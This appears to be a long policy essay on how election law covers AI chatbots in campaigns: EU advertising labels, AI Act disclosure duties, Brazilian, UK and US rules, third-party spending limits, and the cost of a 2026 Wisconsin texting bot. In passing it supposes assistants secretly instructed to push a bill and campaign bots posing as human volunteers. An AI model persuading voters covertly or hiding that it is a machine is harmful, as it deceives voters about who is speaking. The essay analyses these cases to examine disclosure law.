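Payment would change the answer. The guidelines treat benefits in kind, such as discounts or travel, as remuneration, so free access to a commercial model in return for campaigning would probably count as payment. If the party also directs him, he may be acting on its behalf, which raises questions under the law on coordination between groups. The guidelines expressly cover bots that spread messages in a coordinated way, but only where the activity qualifies as a service.

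The general assistant's answer is not political advertising, even if it is persuasive, because nobody designed it to influence the vote. That would change if a party paid to have its name placed in the answer, since the recitals list sponsored search results and paid promotion in rankings among the forms of political advertising. A developer could also favour a cause on its own initiative. If it secretly instructed its assistant to argue for a bill before parliament, as Velez and colleagues did with basic income in their experiment, it would be engaging in political advertising, because it would be trying to influence a legislative process through an in-house activity. Users would nevertheless have no right to a label disclosing this.

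### The gap for in-house use

The European Union created this gap on purpose. Recital 24 says that in-house activities matter only for the chapter on targeting. The reason is mostly constitutional. The EU based the transparency duties on its power over the internal market, which covers services that people normally sell, and the targeting rules on its power over data protection, which applies whether or not anyone is selling anything.

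The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a campaigning organisation, found the draft guidelines unclear on in-house activity (*Feedback on the draft Commission Guidance*, 2025). The final guidelines give four examples of activities that don't need a label. In one, a party pays a public relations firm to prepare an advertisement, then posts it on the party's own social media account. In another, party members hand out campaign goods.

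The result is reasonable for those examples because the public can see who is speaking. A party's account carries its name, and a member handing out party goods is easy to identify. A text from an unknown number doesn't identify its sender in either way. The number of staff and volunteers also used to limit in-house work, so the most extensive campaigns needed paid services and came under the label rules. That number no longer limits how many conversations a party can hold if it has a downloaded model and a competent technician.

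The example of the public relations firm suggests that a party could easily avoid the label by having a contractor build the bot and then operating it itself. The contractor would still have to keep records as a provider, but there would be no publisher to label the texts. However, under Recital 53, the transparency duties apply to whoever provides the service in substance where an artificial contract threatens to defeat them. The party also needs some way of sending the texts. A firm that specialises in political texting would probably count as a publisher, so the label would be required again, whereas a telephone company that carries all kinds of messages looks ancillary. Two voters could therefore receive the same words from the same model, one with a label and one without, because the party used different companies to send them.

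A party that targets voters is somewhat more likely to have to disclose that its messages are political advertising. The European Commission's summary, *New EU rules on political advertising come into effect* (2025), says that "paid and/or targeted" advertisements must carry a label. Article 19 partly supports this by requiring controllers to provide their targeting information together with an indication that the message is a political advertisement. But it does not require the sponsor's name or the cost, and this disclosure requirement does not apply if the party texts people without targeting them or opens a chatbot to anyone.

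A member state that tried to close the gap with its own law would have to contend with Article 4, which forbids national rules on the transparency of political advertising that diverge from the Regulation. It could reply that the EU has not harmonised rules on in-house activity, or that its law concerns the conduct of campaigns, which remains a national matter. Both arguments are reasonable, but a party that objected to the law would also have a decent case. It would be simpler to amend Article 19 to require controllers to name the sponsor. The amendment would cover bots that pick their recipients but not those that use no targeting, and a party could easily identify itself. The Regulation already provides for a review after each European Parliament election, and the definition of political advertising is among the first points the review must cover.

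### What the repository should hold

Article 3 defines a political advertisement as an instance of political advertising. That is clear enough for a poster, but for a bot that holds 5,000 conversations in a day, the advertisement could be each reply, each conversation, the opening text, or the bot as a whole.

Treating every reply as an advertisement is closest to the wording, but it would be absurd in practice because each message would need a label and the repository would receive tens of thousands of entries a day. Treating only the opening text as the advertisement is convenient for vendors, who could file a single sentence, but it would leave out nearly all the persuasion. A researcher who read "Hi, I'm helping Anna's campaign, what matters most to you this year?" in the repository would not learn what the bot went on to claim.

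The best fit is to treat each conversation as one advertisement and the whole operation as a political advertising campaign. The guidelines describe a campaign as linked advertisements made under a contract with common preparation, such as the same basis or tone adapted to different audiences. A vendor's bot matches that closely. Each voter would see the label at the start of the conversation, with a link to a notice that could be largely the same for everyone, and the cost would be that of the campaign. An in-house bot has no contract, so it matches the description less well, but it also carries no label.

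The repository rules leave room for this. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/818* (2026) lists four things to record for each advertisement: information that identifies it, its permanent web address if it has one, the language of the record, and the contents of the transparency notice. The identifying information could be the advertisement's text, an automated transcript, or a unique identifier assigned by the publisher. A vendor that filed only an identifier, such as "Bot 7", and withheld the text would be unlikely to satisfy Article 13, which provides for public access to the advertisements themselves.

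Publishing full transcripts would disclose too much. Voters may mention an illness or how they voted last time, and keeping such remarks in a public archive for seven years would be a worse intrusion than anything the targeting rules prevent. Removing names is not enough to protect people who describe their street and job.

A repository entry for a bot could instead contain:

- the opening message and the label
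- the approved material on the candidate's positions that the bot draws on
- the model's name and version, with the dates of any change
- a random sample of the bot's own messages, checked for details that identify the voter.

The sample of conversations is the most important item. If it is large enough, a journalist or a rival could use it to check whether the bot makes contradictory promises to different voters. Vendors already log conversations for their clients, so drawing the sample should be easy, though checking it for personal details would take some work. Campaigns will object more strongly to publishing the bot's instructions, and they have a point, since the law does not make them publish the strategy memo behind a television advertisement. The instructions could stay in the vendor's records for the authorities to request.

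The European Commission adopted the repository rules in April 2026, but in September it was still working to establish the repository, according to its page on political advertising. Publishers' duties towards the repository begin only when it opens, so there is still time to write a format for conversations.

### Google and Meta stop selling political advertising

Some of the largest sellers of online advertising have meanwhile left the market the Regulation was meant to open up. Euronews (2025) reported three weeks before the rules took full effect that Meta and Google had both decided to end advertisements about politics, elections and social issues in the EU. Meta blamed "significant operational challenges and legal uncertainties" and called the requirements unworkable. TikTok also bans political advertisements.

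The companies' complaint has some merit. Meta announced its decision in July 2025, and the final guidelines appeared only two days before the duties began to apply. The German digital industry also finds the rules difficult. *Implementation of the TTPA with a focus on insertion-order-based advertising* (2026), a guide from the industry association BVDW, leaves out programmatic advertising, the automated buying and selling of advertising space, because the industry cannot yet reliably meet the duties there. The guide mostly covers space that advertisers order directly from publishers.

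The Regulation did not require the companies to leave. Leaving was cheaper for them because they risked fines of up to 6% of turnover and presumably earned modest income from political clients, but other people bear much of the burden.

The platforms' advertising bans probably burden smaller campaigners more than large parties. An established party can reach people through its followers, members and press office, whereas a new party or a local charity could previously pay a platform a small sum to reach people who had never heard of it. The bans cover social issues as well as elections, so they also affect groups that do not support any candidate. In *EU Regulation on Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising*, a guide for civil society organisations, Calabrese (2026) explains the legal tests and then identifies platform policies as "where the real barrier arises". A charity may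 find that Meta will not sell it space for an advertisement that would be lawful with a label.

The Regulation's rule against discrimination only stops providers from turning sponsors away because of where they live or are established. It does not oblige anyone to sell political advertising, so it does not help these groups. The Venice Commission's idea of minimum access to online services would support such an obligation, but it is only advice to states.

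The European Commission replied that the law does not ban political advertising. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU guidelines on political-ads regulation* (2025), the Commission also holds that the rules do not regulate the content of advertisements and rely on sponsors to declare truthfully what they are buying. The Commission's guidelines add that a provider that refuses political advertising must still ask its advertisers for that declaration. The Commission announced an implementation dialogue with the industry for 2026 in the press release accompanying the guidelines, *Commission publishes guidelines to support the implementation of the Regulation*. It has since set up an expert group of advertising providers to collect practical feedback.

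Campaigns that cannot buy advertisements can still use unpaid posts, mailing lists and messaging. In Hungary, Liberties followed the platforms' bans from late October 2025 until the day before the official election campaign began in February 2026, and one of its three subjects was new methods of mobilising voters and collecting their data. AI makes these methods cheaper. A party that once paid Meta to show a labelled advertisement to 100,000 people can now invite them to chat with its own bot. If the party does the work in-house and avoids targeting, the Regulation does not require it to label any of the messages.

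## Telling voters that a machine is speaking, and for whom

A voter who gets a political text from a stranger may want to know whether a person or a machine wrote it, and who is behind it. Lawmakers tend to call both disclosures transparency, but they are separate duties, and a campaign can meet one without the other. For example, a campaign might label its bot as an AI without naming the property developer who pays for it, or send a text signed by the developer that presents a language model as a volunteer called Sam.

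Voters who are told that a machine is writing can guess that it may get facts wrong and that it is probably having the same conversation with thousands of others. If they are also told who is paying, they can guess which facts it has left out.

### Paragraphs 8, 11 and 46 of the 2024 Declaration

The Venice Commission's 2024 Declaration places the duties to disclose the use of AI and the sponsor under different principles. Under paragraph 8, on the voter's freedom to form an opinion, whenever someone uses AI systems in elections, voters should learn that they are interacting with them "rather than with a human". Under paragraph 11, on equality of opportunity, online electoral advertising must always identify itself as advertising and reveal its sponsor and "the dissemination technique being used". Paragraph 46 of the explanatory report repeats the paragraph 11 requirement without defining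 "dissemination technique".

The duty in paragraph 8 is broader, covering any AI system in an election, including a private supporter's bot or an election authority's helpline, but its wording is weaker. The Commission wrote only that voters "should" be told that a machine is speaking. It wrote that the sponsor's name "must" be disclosed, but only in online advertising, so that duty probably doesn't cover a supporter's unpaid bot.

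The dissemination technique presumably includes AI-based targeting and automated mass distribution, since the Commission mentions both later in the same paragraph. A texting campaign would then have to reveal that software chose the recipient and is writing the replies. This overlaps with the notice in paragraph 8, which may be one reason people confuse the two duties.

### Article 50 of the AI Act

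EU law requires the first of these disclosures, that a machine is speaking. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI system no later than the first interaction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* explain how to comply. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the article authoritatively.

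The provider must give this notice, so the duty falls on a vendor like Convos, not on the candidate who hires it. A party that builds its own bot on an open-weight model is both the provider and the user, and an open-source licence does not exempt it. Article 50 therefore closes part of the gap in the EU Political Advertising Regulation, because a party must tell voters that its in-house bot is a machine even though the bot may not need an advertising label.

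Even a retired engineer who runs a bot for his party from home may have to tell voters that it is a machine. The EU's AI Act exempts people who use an AI system for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties of deployers. That exemption does not cover providers, and someone who assembles a bot and puts it into service under his own name is arguably a provider.

The duty does not apply where it is obvious that the other party is an AI. The European Commission (2026) would limit this exception to cases where an average member of the audience has almost no doubt. A bot that texts the general public could not rely on the exception, because its audience includes older people and people with disabilities, who may find it harder to tell. The exception also does not apply merely because most people know chatbots exist.

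The notice is unnecessary if people have "properly reviewed and sent" the AI's drafts and are the voter's main correspondents. A volunteer who sends 300 replies an hour has 12 seconds for each, which would be hard to call a proper review. The European Commission adds that a campaign cannot avoid the duty to give notice merely because a person could have stepped in.

The wording and position of the notice matter too. In the European Commission's view, it is insufficient to:

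- mention the AI only in terms and conditions or behind a link
- refer vaguely to an "assistant"
- state that the system "uses LLMs" (large language models)
- rely on a watermark that only software can read.

One prominent notice that the system is an AI is usually enough, but the system must also say so whenever someone asks or seems confused, and riskier settings call for reminders. The European Commission's examples include financial and health advice but not elections, though a ten-message conversation designed to change someone's vote carries a similar risk of misleading them.

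The European Commission wants AI agents to disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting, because people need to know where an agent's authority comes from and who is accountable for what it does. A party's in-house campaign agent would then have to name the party, which the EU Political Advertising Regulation does not require. This would be useful, but its legal basis is weak. Article 50(1) of the AI Act mentions only the first duty, so a party could reasonably argue that guidelines cannot add the second.

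Two other parts of Article 50 matter less for conversations. Providers must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, but voters cannot see these marks. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* explains that generative systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Deployers must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest that they publish without human review. This would cover a party blog that posts unchecked AI articles, but probably not a private exchange of texts.

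### Brazil's rule on campaign chatbots

Since 2024, Brazil's Tribunal Superior Eleitoral has regulated the chatbots, avatars and synthetic content that campaigns use to communicate with people (*Resolução nº 23.732*, 2024). Campaigns must state explicitly and prominently that AI made the content, and which technology they used. They must not simulate a conversation with the candidate "or another real person" (in translation). If a campaign breaks the rule, the internet company or a court must remove the content or shut the service down. A court may also investigate under a provision whose penalties include cancelling a candidacy or removing the winner from office.

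The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral left this paragraph of the rules unchanged when it amended them in March 2026. The amended rules ban publishing new AI content that uses a candidate's image, voice or statements, even with a label, from 72 hours before voting ends to 24 hours afterwards. The word for statements, *manifestação*, is broad, so the ban may also cover a bot that writes new summaries of a candidate's remarks on the eve of the vote.

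Brazil's ban on simulated conversations applies even when the bot is labelled as an AI. Delphi's chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips would have been illegal there even with that label on every message.

Voters may treat what a bot imitating a candidate tells them as the candidate's promise, even if the bot is labelled. Opponents of a ban on such bots can object that the label prevents deception and that candidates already sign letters other people write. But a candidate can read a letter before signing it, which is impossible with thousands of replies a day. The ban also restricts campaigns little, because a bot can just as easily explain the candidate's policies in the third person.

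The words "another real person" also bar a campaign from having its bot sign as one of its actual volunteers. They don't cover an invented volunteer, so only the labelling rule protects voters from the bot called Sam.

### Naming the sponsor

In the EU, voters see the sponsor's name on a label only if someone provides an advertising service. The UK rule depends mainly on who is speaking. Since November 2023, the Elections Act 2022 has required digital campaign material to carry an imprint with the name and address of its promoter and of anyone the promoter publishes it for. This applies to paid political advertisements whoever publishes them, and to unpaid election material if it comes from a party, a candidate, an elected office-holder or a registered campaigner.

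A British party must name itself in an imprint even on campaign material it produces in-house. The imprint must be part of the material or, if that is impracticable, directly accessible from it, so a short message could use a link. The imprint does not show voters that a machine wrote the message.

American federal law requires political committees to state on most of their public advertising who paid for it. Independent groups must also state whether a candidate authorised it. But in 2002 the Federal Election Commission, the agency that enforces these rules, advised a company that political text messages did not need this disclaimer because they were too short. That advice was reasonable for a single 160-character message, but not for a bot that can exchange ten or more texts with the same person.

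Brazil goes furthest, with a constitution that protects free expression but forbids anonymity. The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's campaign rules protect the online opinions of voters who are "identified or identifiable" (in translation). They make an exception for messages that an individual sends privately to people who have agreed to receive them. This exception would probably cover a supporter's bot that chats with willing friends, but not one that texts strangers.

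| Rules | Must say that a machine is writing | Must name who is behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 Declaration (advisory) | Any AI system in an election | Online electoral advertising |
| EU | AI systems that interact directly with people, unless it is obvious | Advertising published as a service, and AI agents on the European Commission's reading |
| UK imprint rules | Nobody | Paid material from anyone, and unpaid material from parties, candidates and registered campaigners |
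| Brazil | Campaign chatbots and avatars | Anyone who campaigns online |
| United States | Campaigns that use virtual assistants in California and North Dakota | Political committees, on most public advertising |

### Anonymous political speech

The best-known defence of anonymous campaigning comes from a US Supreme Court case. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her $100 because its law required a name and address on campaign literature.

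In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign literature by seven votes to two. It reasoned that authors may fear retaliation or want readers to judge an argument on its merits, that the name of an unknown private citizen tells readers little, and that Ohio had other laws against fraud. The Court distinguished the ban from rules that make campaigns report their spending. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), eight of the nine justices accepted a rule that groups must identify themselves in their broadcast election advertisements. American law therefore protects a lone pamphleteer's anonymity much more than an organised spender's.

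The Venice Commission wrote that prohibiting parties and candidates from campaigning anonymously "could also be justified". This conflicts with *McIntyre* less than it first appears to, because the statement is cautious and covers only parties and candidates, and Margaret McIntyre was neither. The Commission would require third parties to name themselves in online advertising, but it did not suggest a general ban on their anonymous campaigning. Brazil's rule, however, is incompatible with *McIntyre*.

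People at the meeting could see McIntyre, and she could hand out only so many leaflets. A supporter who runs an AI bot is invisible and may reach thousands of people a day, who cannot tell whether the messages come from one enthusiast, a large movement or a foreign government. But a larger audience does not reduce the fear of retaliation. A teacher who argues for an unpopular school merger has more to lose if the whole town receives her messages.

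Keeping the two duties separate avoids much of this conflict. The teacher can reveal that a machine is writing without giving up her anonymity. Her bot could add that it belongs to a private individual with no link to any campaign, so voters would know roughly what kind of speaker is behind it. If a party said the same of its own bot, it would be lying, and a state could punish that without requiring every private citizen to give their name publicly. A state could also ask people running large operations to give their names confidentially to the election authority.

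### An opening text that meets both duties

Suppose that Clean Water Now, an invented environmental group, supports Anna Berg for mayor but is not part of her campaign. It hires a vendor to text voters, and the bot's first message reads:

> Political ad: I'm an AI, not a person, texting for Clean Water Now. We back Anna Berg for mayor but aren't part of her campaign. What local issue matters most to you? Who paid and why you got this: (link)

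The first sentence meets paragraph 8 of the Declaration and Article 50. It uses plain words, and the voter reads it before replying. It also names the sponsor and identifies the message as advertising, as paragraph 11 requires. Without the second sentence, a voter who read "texting about Anna Berg" would assume that the candidate had sent the message.

The link leads to details that would not fit in the message, such as the cost, the source of the money and how the group chose its recipients, which covers the dissemination technique. In the EU, that page could also serve as the transparency notice. The statement that an AI is writing must stay in the message, because the European Commission does not accept that disclosure if it appears only behind a link.

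With a short link, the message is about 220 characters long, so it takes two standard texts instead of one. The extra cost seems minor for a campaign that can afford a vendor.

A bot that discloses what it is at the start of a conversation should not hide it later. If the voter asks whether she is talking to a real person, the bot has to tell her that she isn't. If a staff member takes over the conversation, the staff member should tell the voter, because the bot's earlier notice is no longer accurate. A bot that resumes the conversation a month later should repeat the whole introduction, since few people will remember it.

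### How voters react

Campaigns lose some goodwill when they disclose that a machine is speaking. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) recruited 1,800 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them and read about outreach from a campaign that disagreed with them on it. The researchers randomly varied whether a human campaigner or an AI chatbot would hold the conversation, and whether its purpose was to inform or to persuade.

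The table shows how the average answer changed on a scale from 1 to 7, with the American figure first.

| Reaction | Chatbot instead of a human | Persuasion instead of information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Willing to take part | No detectable change | −0.18 (could be chance) and −0.23 |
| Finds the outreach acceptable | −0.58 and −0.55 | −0.50 and −0.57 |
| Feels that it threatens their freedom | +0.19 and +0.27 | +0.87 and +0.79 |
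| Thinks worse of the organisation | +0.55 and +0.48 | +0.38 and +0.40 |
| Plans to avoid campaign contact in future | +0.38 and +0.50 | +0.42 and +0.56 |

People objected to the chatbot mainly as an improper way to campaign. They felt their freedom was at stake mostly when a message was meant to change their minds, whether it came from a person or a machine. A notice that mentions only the AI therefore leaves out the intent to persuade, which worries people more. Naming the sponsor at least hints at that intent.

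The chatbot did not make people less willing to talk, though willingness was already low. A campaign that looks only at its reply rates could therefore miss the damage to its reputation. In the UK, the chatbot's disadvantage was smaller on several measures when the outreach was openly persuasive, probably because people already disliked that kind of outreach. Campaigns that only want to inform voters may lose the most goodwill by using AI.

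Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured reactions to a short description rather than a real conversation, and the campaign described was always from the opposing side. Supporters might be more forgiving. They also told everyone whether the campaigner was human or AI, so they did not test what happens when a campaign hides its bot. Presumably the campaign avoids the penalty with voters until someone finds out, which gives campaigns a reason to hide their bots unless the law makes all of them disclose.

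Telling people that AI wrote a message does not seem to make it less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues found no significant effect, even though about 95% of those who saw a label believed it.

A warning that the chatbot was politically biased worked better in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. A sponsor's name is a milder signal than such a warning, but it gives voters the same kind of information, so the sponsor notice is more likely than the AI notice to put them on their guard. Neither notice will protect voters fully, since participants in the *Nature* experiments knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them and still changed their minds. The stronger reason for both duties is that voters are entitled to know whom they are dealing with, even if knowing changes few votes.

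### How often American campaigns disclose AI

Few American campaigns voluntarily disclose their use of AI. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, listed 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office from 2023 to 2025 and collected text and images from their websites, X accounts and emails. They could score the content of 7,144 candidates, using Pangram, a commercial detector, for the text and an OpenAI model for the images.

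The detectors flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images as AI-generated. AI use rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 in state legislative and US House races, though the 2025 House figure comes from only 12 candidates in special elections. Challengers used more AI than incumbents, whose scores were about 20% lower.

The researchers found a single statement on the websites that the content included AI-generated material. They also checked 505 X posts with images that the model had flagged and found no disclosure by the candidate or the platform. Another 129 candidates listed AI tools in their spending reports, most often for outreach and logistics. The detectors found no AI content from about half of them. Some of those tools may have written private messages to voters, which the researchers could not see.

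The figure for images is the least reliable. In a test on 340 images, half of them AI-generated according to an earlier study, the model wrongly flagged 5.2% of them, or about one in ten of the genuine images. That rate is higher than the 6.1% it flagged in the campaigns' posts, so many of the flagged images could be ordinary photographs, and a missing label on a photograph is not a failure to disclose. The text detector has a better record, but it can miss AI that only edited a person's writing. The study did not cover video.

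The researchers then compared candidates before and after their state's AI election law took effect, using candidates in other states as a reference. Across all offices, they found no measurable effect. Federal candidates under such a law used slightly less AI, but state and municipal candidates did not. Because the study compared several groups and measures, this difference could be due to chance, and Gueorguieva and colleagues warn that it does not show that the laws changed anyone's behaviour.

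Most of these laws cover only deceptive content, and the researchers did not judge whether what they found was deceptive, so their findings don't establish that campaigns are ignoring the laws. A candidate who uses AI to write an accurate page about road repairs usually breaks no rule by leaving out a label.

### Why state laws miss an honest persuasion bot

Between 2019 and 2025, 26 American states passed laws on AI in elections. Texas and Minnesota prohibited certain content, and the other 24 required disclosure. By Gueorguieva and colleagues' count, 17 of the 26 laws are explicitly limited to deception. Many apply only for a set period before an election, usually 90 days.

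Legislators were thinking of deepfakes, such as a fabricated recording of a candidate confessing to a crime. The test in Oregon's law, for example, is whether an image or recording gives a reasonable person a "materially different understanding or impression" from the unaltered original. A bot's typed argument about property tax has no original and, if accurate, doesn't mislead anyone about what a candidate said or did. The law would not apply even if the bot claimed to be a neighbor named Sam, because that deception is about the speaker, not the candidate.

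Dropping the word "deceptive" from election laws would not be enough to cover text conversations. Wisconsin's law on communications meant to influence an election does not require deception, but it covers only synthetic audio and video. A bill that Representative Shontel Brown introduced in Congress in October 2026 would also leave out text conversations, because it would require labels only on simulated or altered video and audio of candidates.

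Since 2019, California has banned using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote, but only if the operator also means to deceive them about the content of the message. An accurate bot that poses as a person could therefore escape the ban. A newer rule in California and North Dakota, which requires virtual assistants to be disclosed in the first message, fits the problem much better because it depends on whether the voter is talking to a machine. Other states could copy it without having to define deception, and private supporters could remain anonymous.

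## Third-party spending when persuasion becomes cheap

Clean Water Now, the invented group whose bot supports Anna Berg without belonging to her campaign, is a third party. Election law has mostly regulated such groups through their spending. Some states cap what a third party may spend, and others make it register or file accounts once its spending passes a certain sum. These rules rest on the assumption that a group that spends little can't have much influence. A bot that argues with voters for a few dollars each, or for almost nothing, weakens that assumption, but how much depends on what the conversations actually cost. The best-documented case, a 2026 texting campaign in Wisconsin, was not as cheap as it first appears.

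### The standards on third-party money

In General Comment 25, the UN Human Rights Committee accepted limits on campaign spending "on behalf of any candidate or party", a phrase broad enough to cover a supporter's money as well as a candidate's own. But the Committee wrote only that limits "may be justified", so a state without any does not breach the Covenant on this point. The comment also does not support limits on anything other than spending, such as the number of voters a group contacts.

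In the Council of Europe's *Recommendation Rec(2003)4* (2003), the Committee of Ministers asked governments to consider limits on campaign spending and to require records of all expenditure, "direct and indirect", for each party, list and candidate. It extended the rules on donations to bodies connected with a party or under its control. No article deals with independent groups, though "indirect" spending could perhaps include theirs.

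The Venice Commission and ODIHR, the OSCE's office for elections and human rights, filled the gap with their advisory *Joint Guidelines on Political Party Regulation* (2020). They define third parties as having no legal ties to any contestant and not coordinating with one. They recommend that states let third parties raise money and express political views, under donation and spending rules similar to those for parties. Otherwise a donor who has given a party the legal maximum can spend more through a friendly association. Ideally, they would apply the ceiling on party donations to third parties too, but only to groups that mean to benefit particular parties. A charity that campaigns about hospital waiting times in general would be exempt.

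*Guidelines on Political Finance*, a Council of Europe handbook (Jouan-Stonestreet, 2025), uses a broader definition. Its "non-contestant campaigners" include individuals and groups that promote or oppose a specific issue. It describes campaign finance as a cycle in which a regulator asks where the money comes from, what it pays for, when the campaigner reports it and who checks. Because the cycle tracks money, it doesn't cover a bot that costs nothing.

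National rules have the same gap. An OSCE discussion paper on third parties gives as examples reporting duties in the UK, donation limits in Ireland, spending limits in Latvia, and a Belgian ban on buying media advertising. All four apply to money or to something a campaigner buys. Even the 2024 Declaration, as the Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the cancellation of election results by Constitutional Courts* summarises it, calls for transparent funding of online activity and possible limits on what parties spend on digital advertising.

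### Bowman and the £5 limit

Phyllis Bowman ran the Society for the Protection of the Unborn Child, a British anti-abortion group with about 50,000 members. The main parties treated abortion as a matter for each MP's conscience, so before the April 1992 general election she organized the distribution of 1.5 million leaflets on where local candidates stood. About 25,000 went to Halifax. The leaflet there began by stating that it was not telling anyone how to vote, then described the three candidates' positions in terms that made the Society's preference fairly clear.

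Section 75 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 made it a crime for anyone to spend more than £5 on promoting a candidate in the weeks before an election without the authority of the candidate's agent. Prosecutors charged Bowman, but the judge directed her acquittal because the summons had come too late. She still had reason to fear prosecution, since courts had convicted and fined her in 1979 and 1982 over earlier election leaflets.

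In *Bowman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the British government told the European Court of Human Rights that the limit on third-party spending kept the contest fair between candidates, who could spend only about £8,300 each on average. It added that the limit protected candidates from powerful interest groups and stopped single issues from taking over the campaign. The Court agreed that equality between candidates was a legitimate aim and accepted that states may restrict speech before an election in ways that would not normally be acceptable.

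The court held, by fourteen votes to six, that the £5 limit was disproportionate because it was for practical purposes a "total barrier" to Bowman's campaign. The government had suggested that she could write to the newspapers or stand for Parliament herself, but she could not make an editor print her material, and standing required a £500 deposit that she would probably lose. Newspapers could support any candidate they liked, and parties could spend without limit on national advertising as long as it did not promote a particular local candidate.

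Judge Valticos, dissenting, pointed out that Bowman's spending was substantial, because it had paid for 1.5 million leaflets. Judges Loizou, Baka and Jambrek objected more persuasively that a candidate whose budget is capped may be unable to answer an attack by a wealthy outsider, so the outsider needs a cap as well.

The Court therefore let states limit third-party spending if the limit leaves room for a real campaign. Parliament raised the spending limit to £500 in 2000 and kept the offence. In October 2004 the Crown Court at Basildon convicted the appellant in *Regina v Terence Holding* on three counts of unauthorised election spending and gave him a conditional discharge.

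In 1992, £5 would not have covered the paper to leaflet one street in Halifax. A supporter who already owns a powerful computer could now run a downloaded language model for more than a day on £5 of electricity. The old limit would hardly restrict him, but it would still stop someone who wanted to campaign with printed leaflets. The test in *Bowman* was whether the law left a person an effective way to reach voters. The answer would now depend on whether that person can set up a chatbot, which is a poor basis for deciding who may campaign. The dissenters' objection is also somewhat weaker if a candidate can answer an attack as cheaply as an outsider can make it.

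Section 75 also depends on separating spending for a particular candidate from spending for a party in general. *Regulating Election Finance*, a review by the Committee on Standards in Public Life, a British advisory body, records contributors' concerns that digital campaigning helps larger parties aim national money at marginal seats. A bot can campaign for both party and candidate in one conversation. It might begin with the party's health policy, which is national campaigning, and then argue for the local candidate because the voter asks who is standing. Nobody could divide the cost between the two spending limits beforehand, though the transcripts would allow a rough division later.

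### Independent spending in the United States

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court upheld limits on contributions to candidates, because a large gift may buy a favour, but struck down limits on independent spending. The Court reasoned that a supporter's spending is worth less to the candidate, and is less likely to be part of a bargain, when the two don't coordinate. It also rejected the aim that persuaded the judges in Strasbourg, holding that restricting some speakers to strengthen the relative voice of others was "wholly foreign to the First Amendment".

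*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) extended this protection to independent spending by corporations and unions. Later that year a federal appeals court allowed groups that spend only independently to accept unlimited donations, which led to super PACs. An American limit on third-party spending would fail in court whatever the amount. The remaining tools are disclosure and the rule that spending counts as a contribution when the group coordinates it with the candidate.

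American and European law still share the premise that almost every way of reaching a mass audience costs money. The Court in *Buckley* treated a limit on spending as a limit on speech for that reason, and European states limit spending because whoever has more money can reach more people. Cheap persuasion therefore weakens both the case for European limits and the American argument that a cap on spending necessarily limits speech.

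### Why money stood in for influence

Auditors could use total spending to estimate reasonably well how much campaigning had taken place when printers and broadcasters charged everyone similar prices, each extra voter cost money to reach, and every purchase left an invoice.

Candidates and outside groups spent a record $144.5 million on the 2025 Wisconsin Supreme Court election, according to Vorpahl and Howell (2026), but the candidate Elon Musk backed lost. In 2026, the candidates for another seat on the court raised only $6.5 million between them. Bolts' *Liberals Gain Seat on Wisconsin Supreme Court* reports that television advertising came to about $4 million by the day before the vote, compared with more than $75 million a year earlier. The liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, won by 20 points. Spending limits control how much more campaigning one side can buy than the other, not who wins.

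Even for that purpose, the limits need updating when prices change. The Venice Commission and ODIHR recommend linking spending limits to inflation, which made sense when campaign costs rose with other prices. If the cost of reaching a voter falls while the cap rises with inflation, a third party can do more campaigning at each successive election without exceeding the cap. The two bodies also list the cost of campaign materials and services among the factors that usually determine a limit, so a state could lower its cap as those costs fell. But a lower cap would disadvantage groups that still rely on leaflets and village halls, whose costs AI does not reduce.

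### The Wisconsin texting bot

A co-founder of Defend Our Courts, a PAC supporting Taylor, said most Wisconsin residents had not decided whom to support less than two months before the 2026 vote. The PAC hired Convos to text people it had identified as undecided. According to figures that trace back to the vendor, the bot texted 1,172,587 voters and held 21,316 conversations for about $84,000, or about 7 cents per voter contacted and $3.94 per conversation.

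The number of conversations is uncertain. In Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), Defend Our Courts said that over 1.1 million voters were texted and over 10,000 responded. Deseret News also reported more than 10,000 conversations, in less than three weeks. The larger conversation count may include people twice if they came back on another day, or the smaller ones may be cautious estimates. With 10,000 conversations, the cost of each rises to $8.40.

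The $84,000 figure also needs checking, and the PAC's campaign finance report should show what it paid its contractor. The report would not show how many voters wrote back, which is the most important number for judging the bot's influence. That number would still come from a company that sells bots.

America Votes, which supported the same candidate, said that its Wisconsin coalition of 18 organisations had knocked on more than 90,000 doors and made over 220,000 phone calls, while partners sent over a million texts and 1.1 million pieces of mail. One PAC with one contractor texted about as many people as that whole coalition did. Bulk texting has made opening texts on that scale possible for years, and AI added the ability to answer everyone who replied. A spokesperson for Taylor's campaign told Wisconsin Public Radio that it "can't control the activity of outside groups in this race".

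### What a changed vote cost

A simple formula turns these figures into a price for influence:

**cost per changed vote = spending ÷ (contacts × share who converse × effect per conversation)**

The effect is the share of people talking with the bot who change their vote. By the vendor's figures, 1.8% of the 1,172,587 voters talked with it. If one in 100 of them changed their vote, the bot changed about 213 votes at $394 each, and if three in 100 did, it changed about 639 at $131 each. The table also includes estimates using the lower count of conversations and the one-in-25 rate from the American election experiment.

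| Votes changed per 100 conversations | Cost with 21,316 conversations | Cost with 10,000 conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $394 | $840 |
| 3 | $131 | $280 |
| 4 | $99 | $210 |

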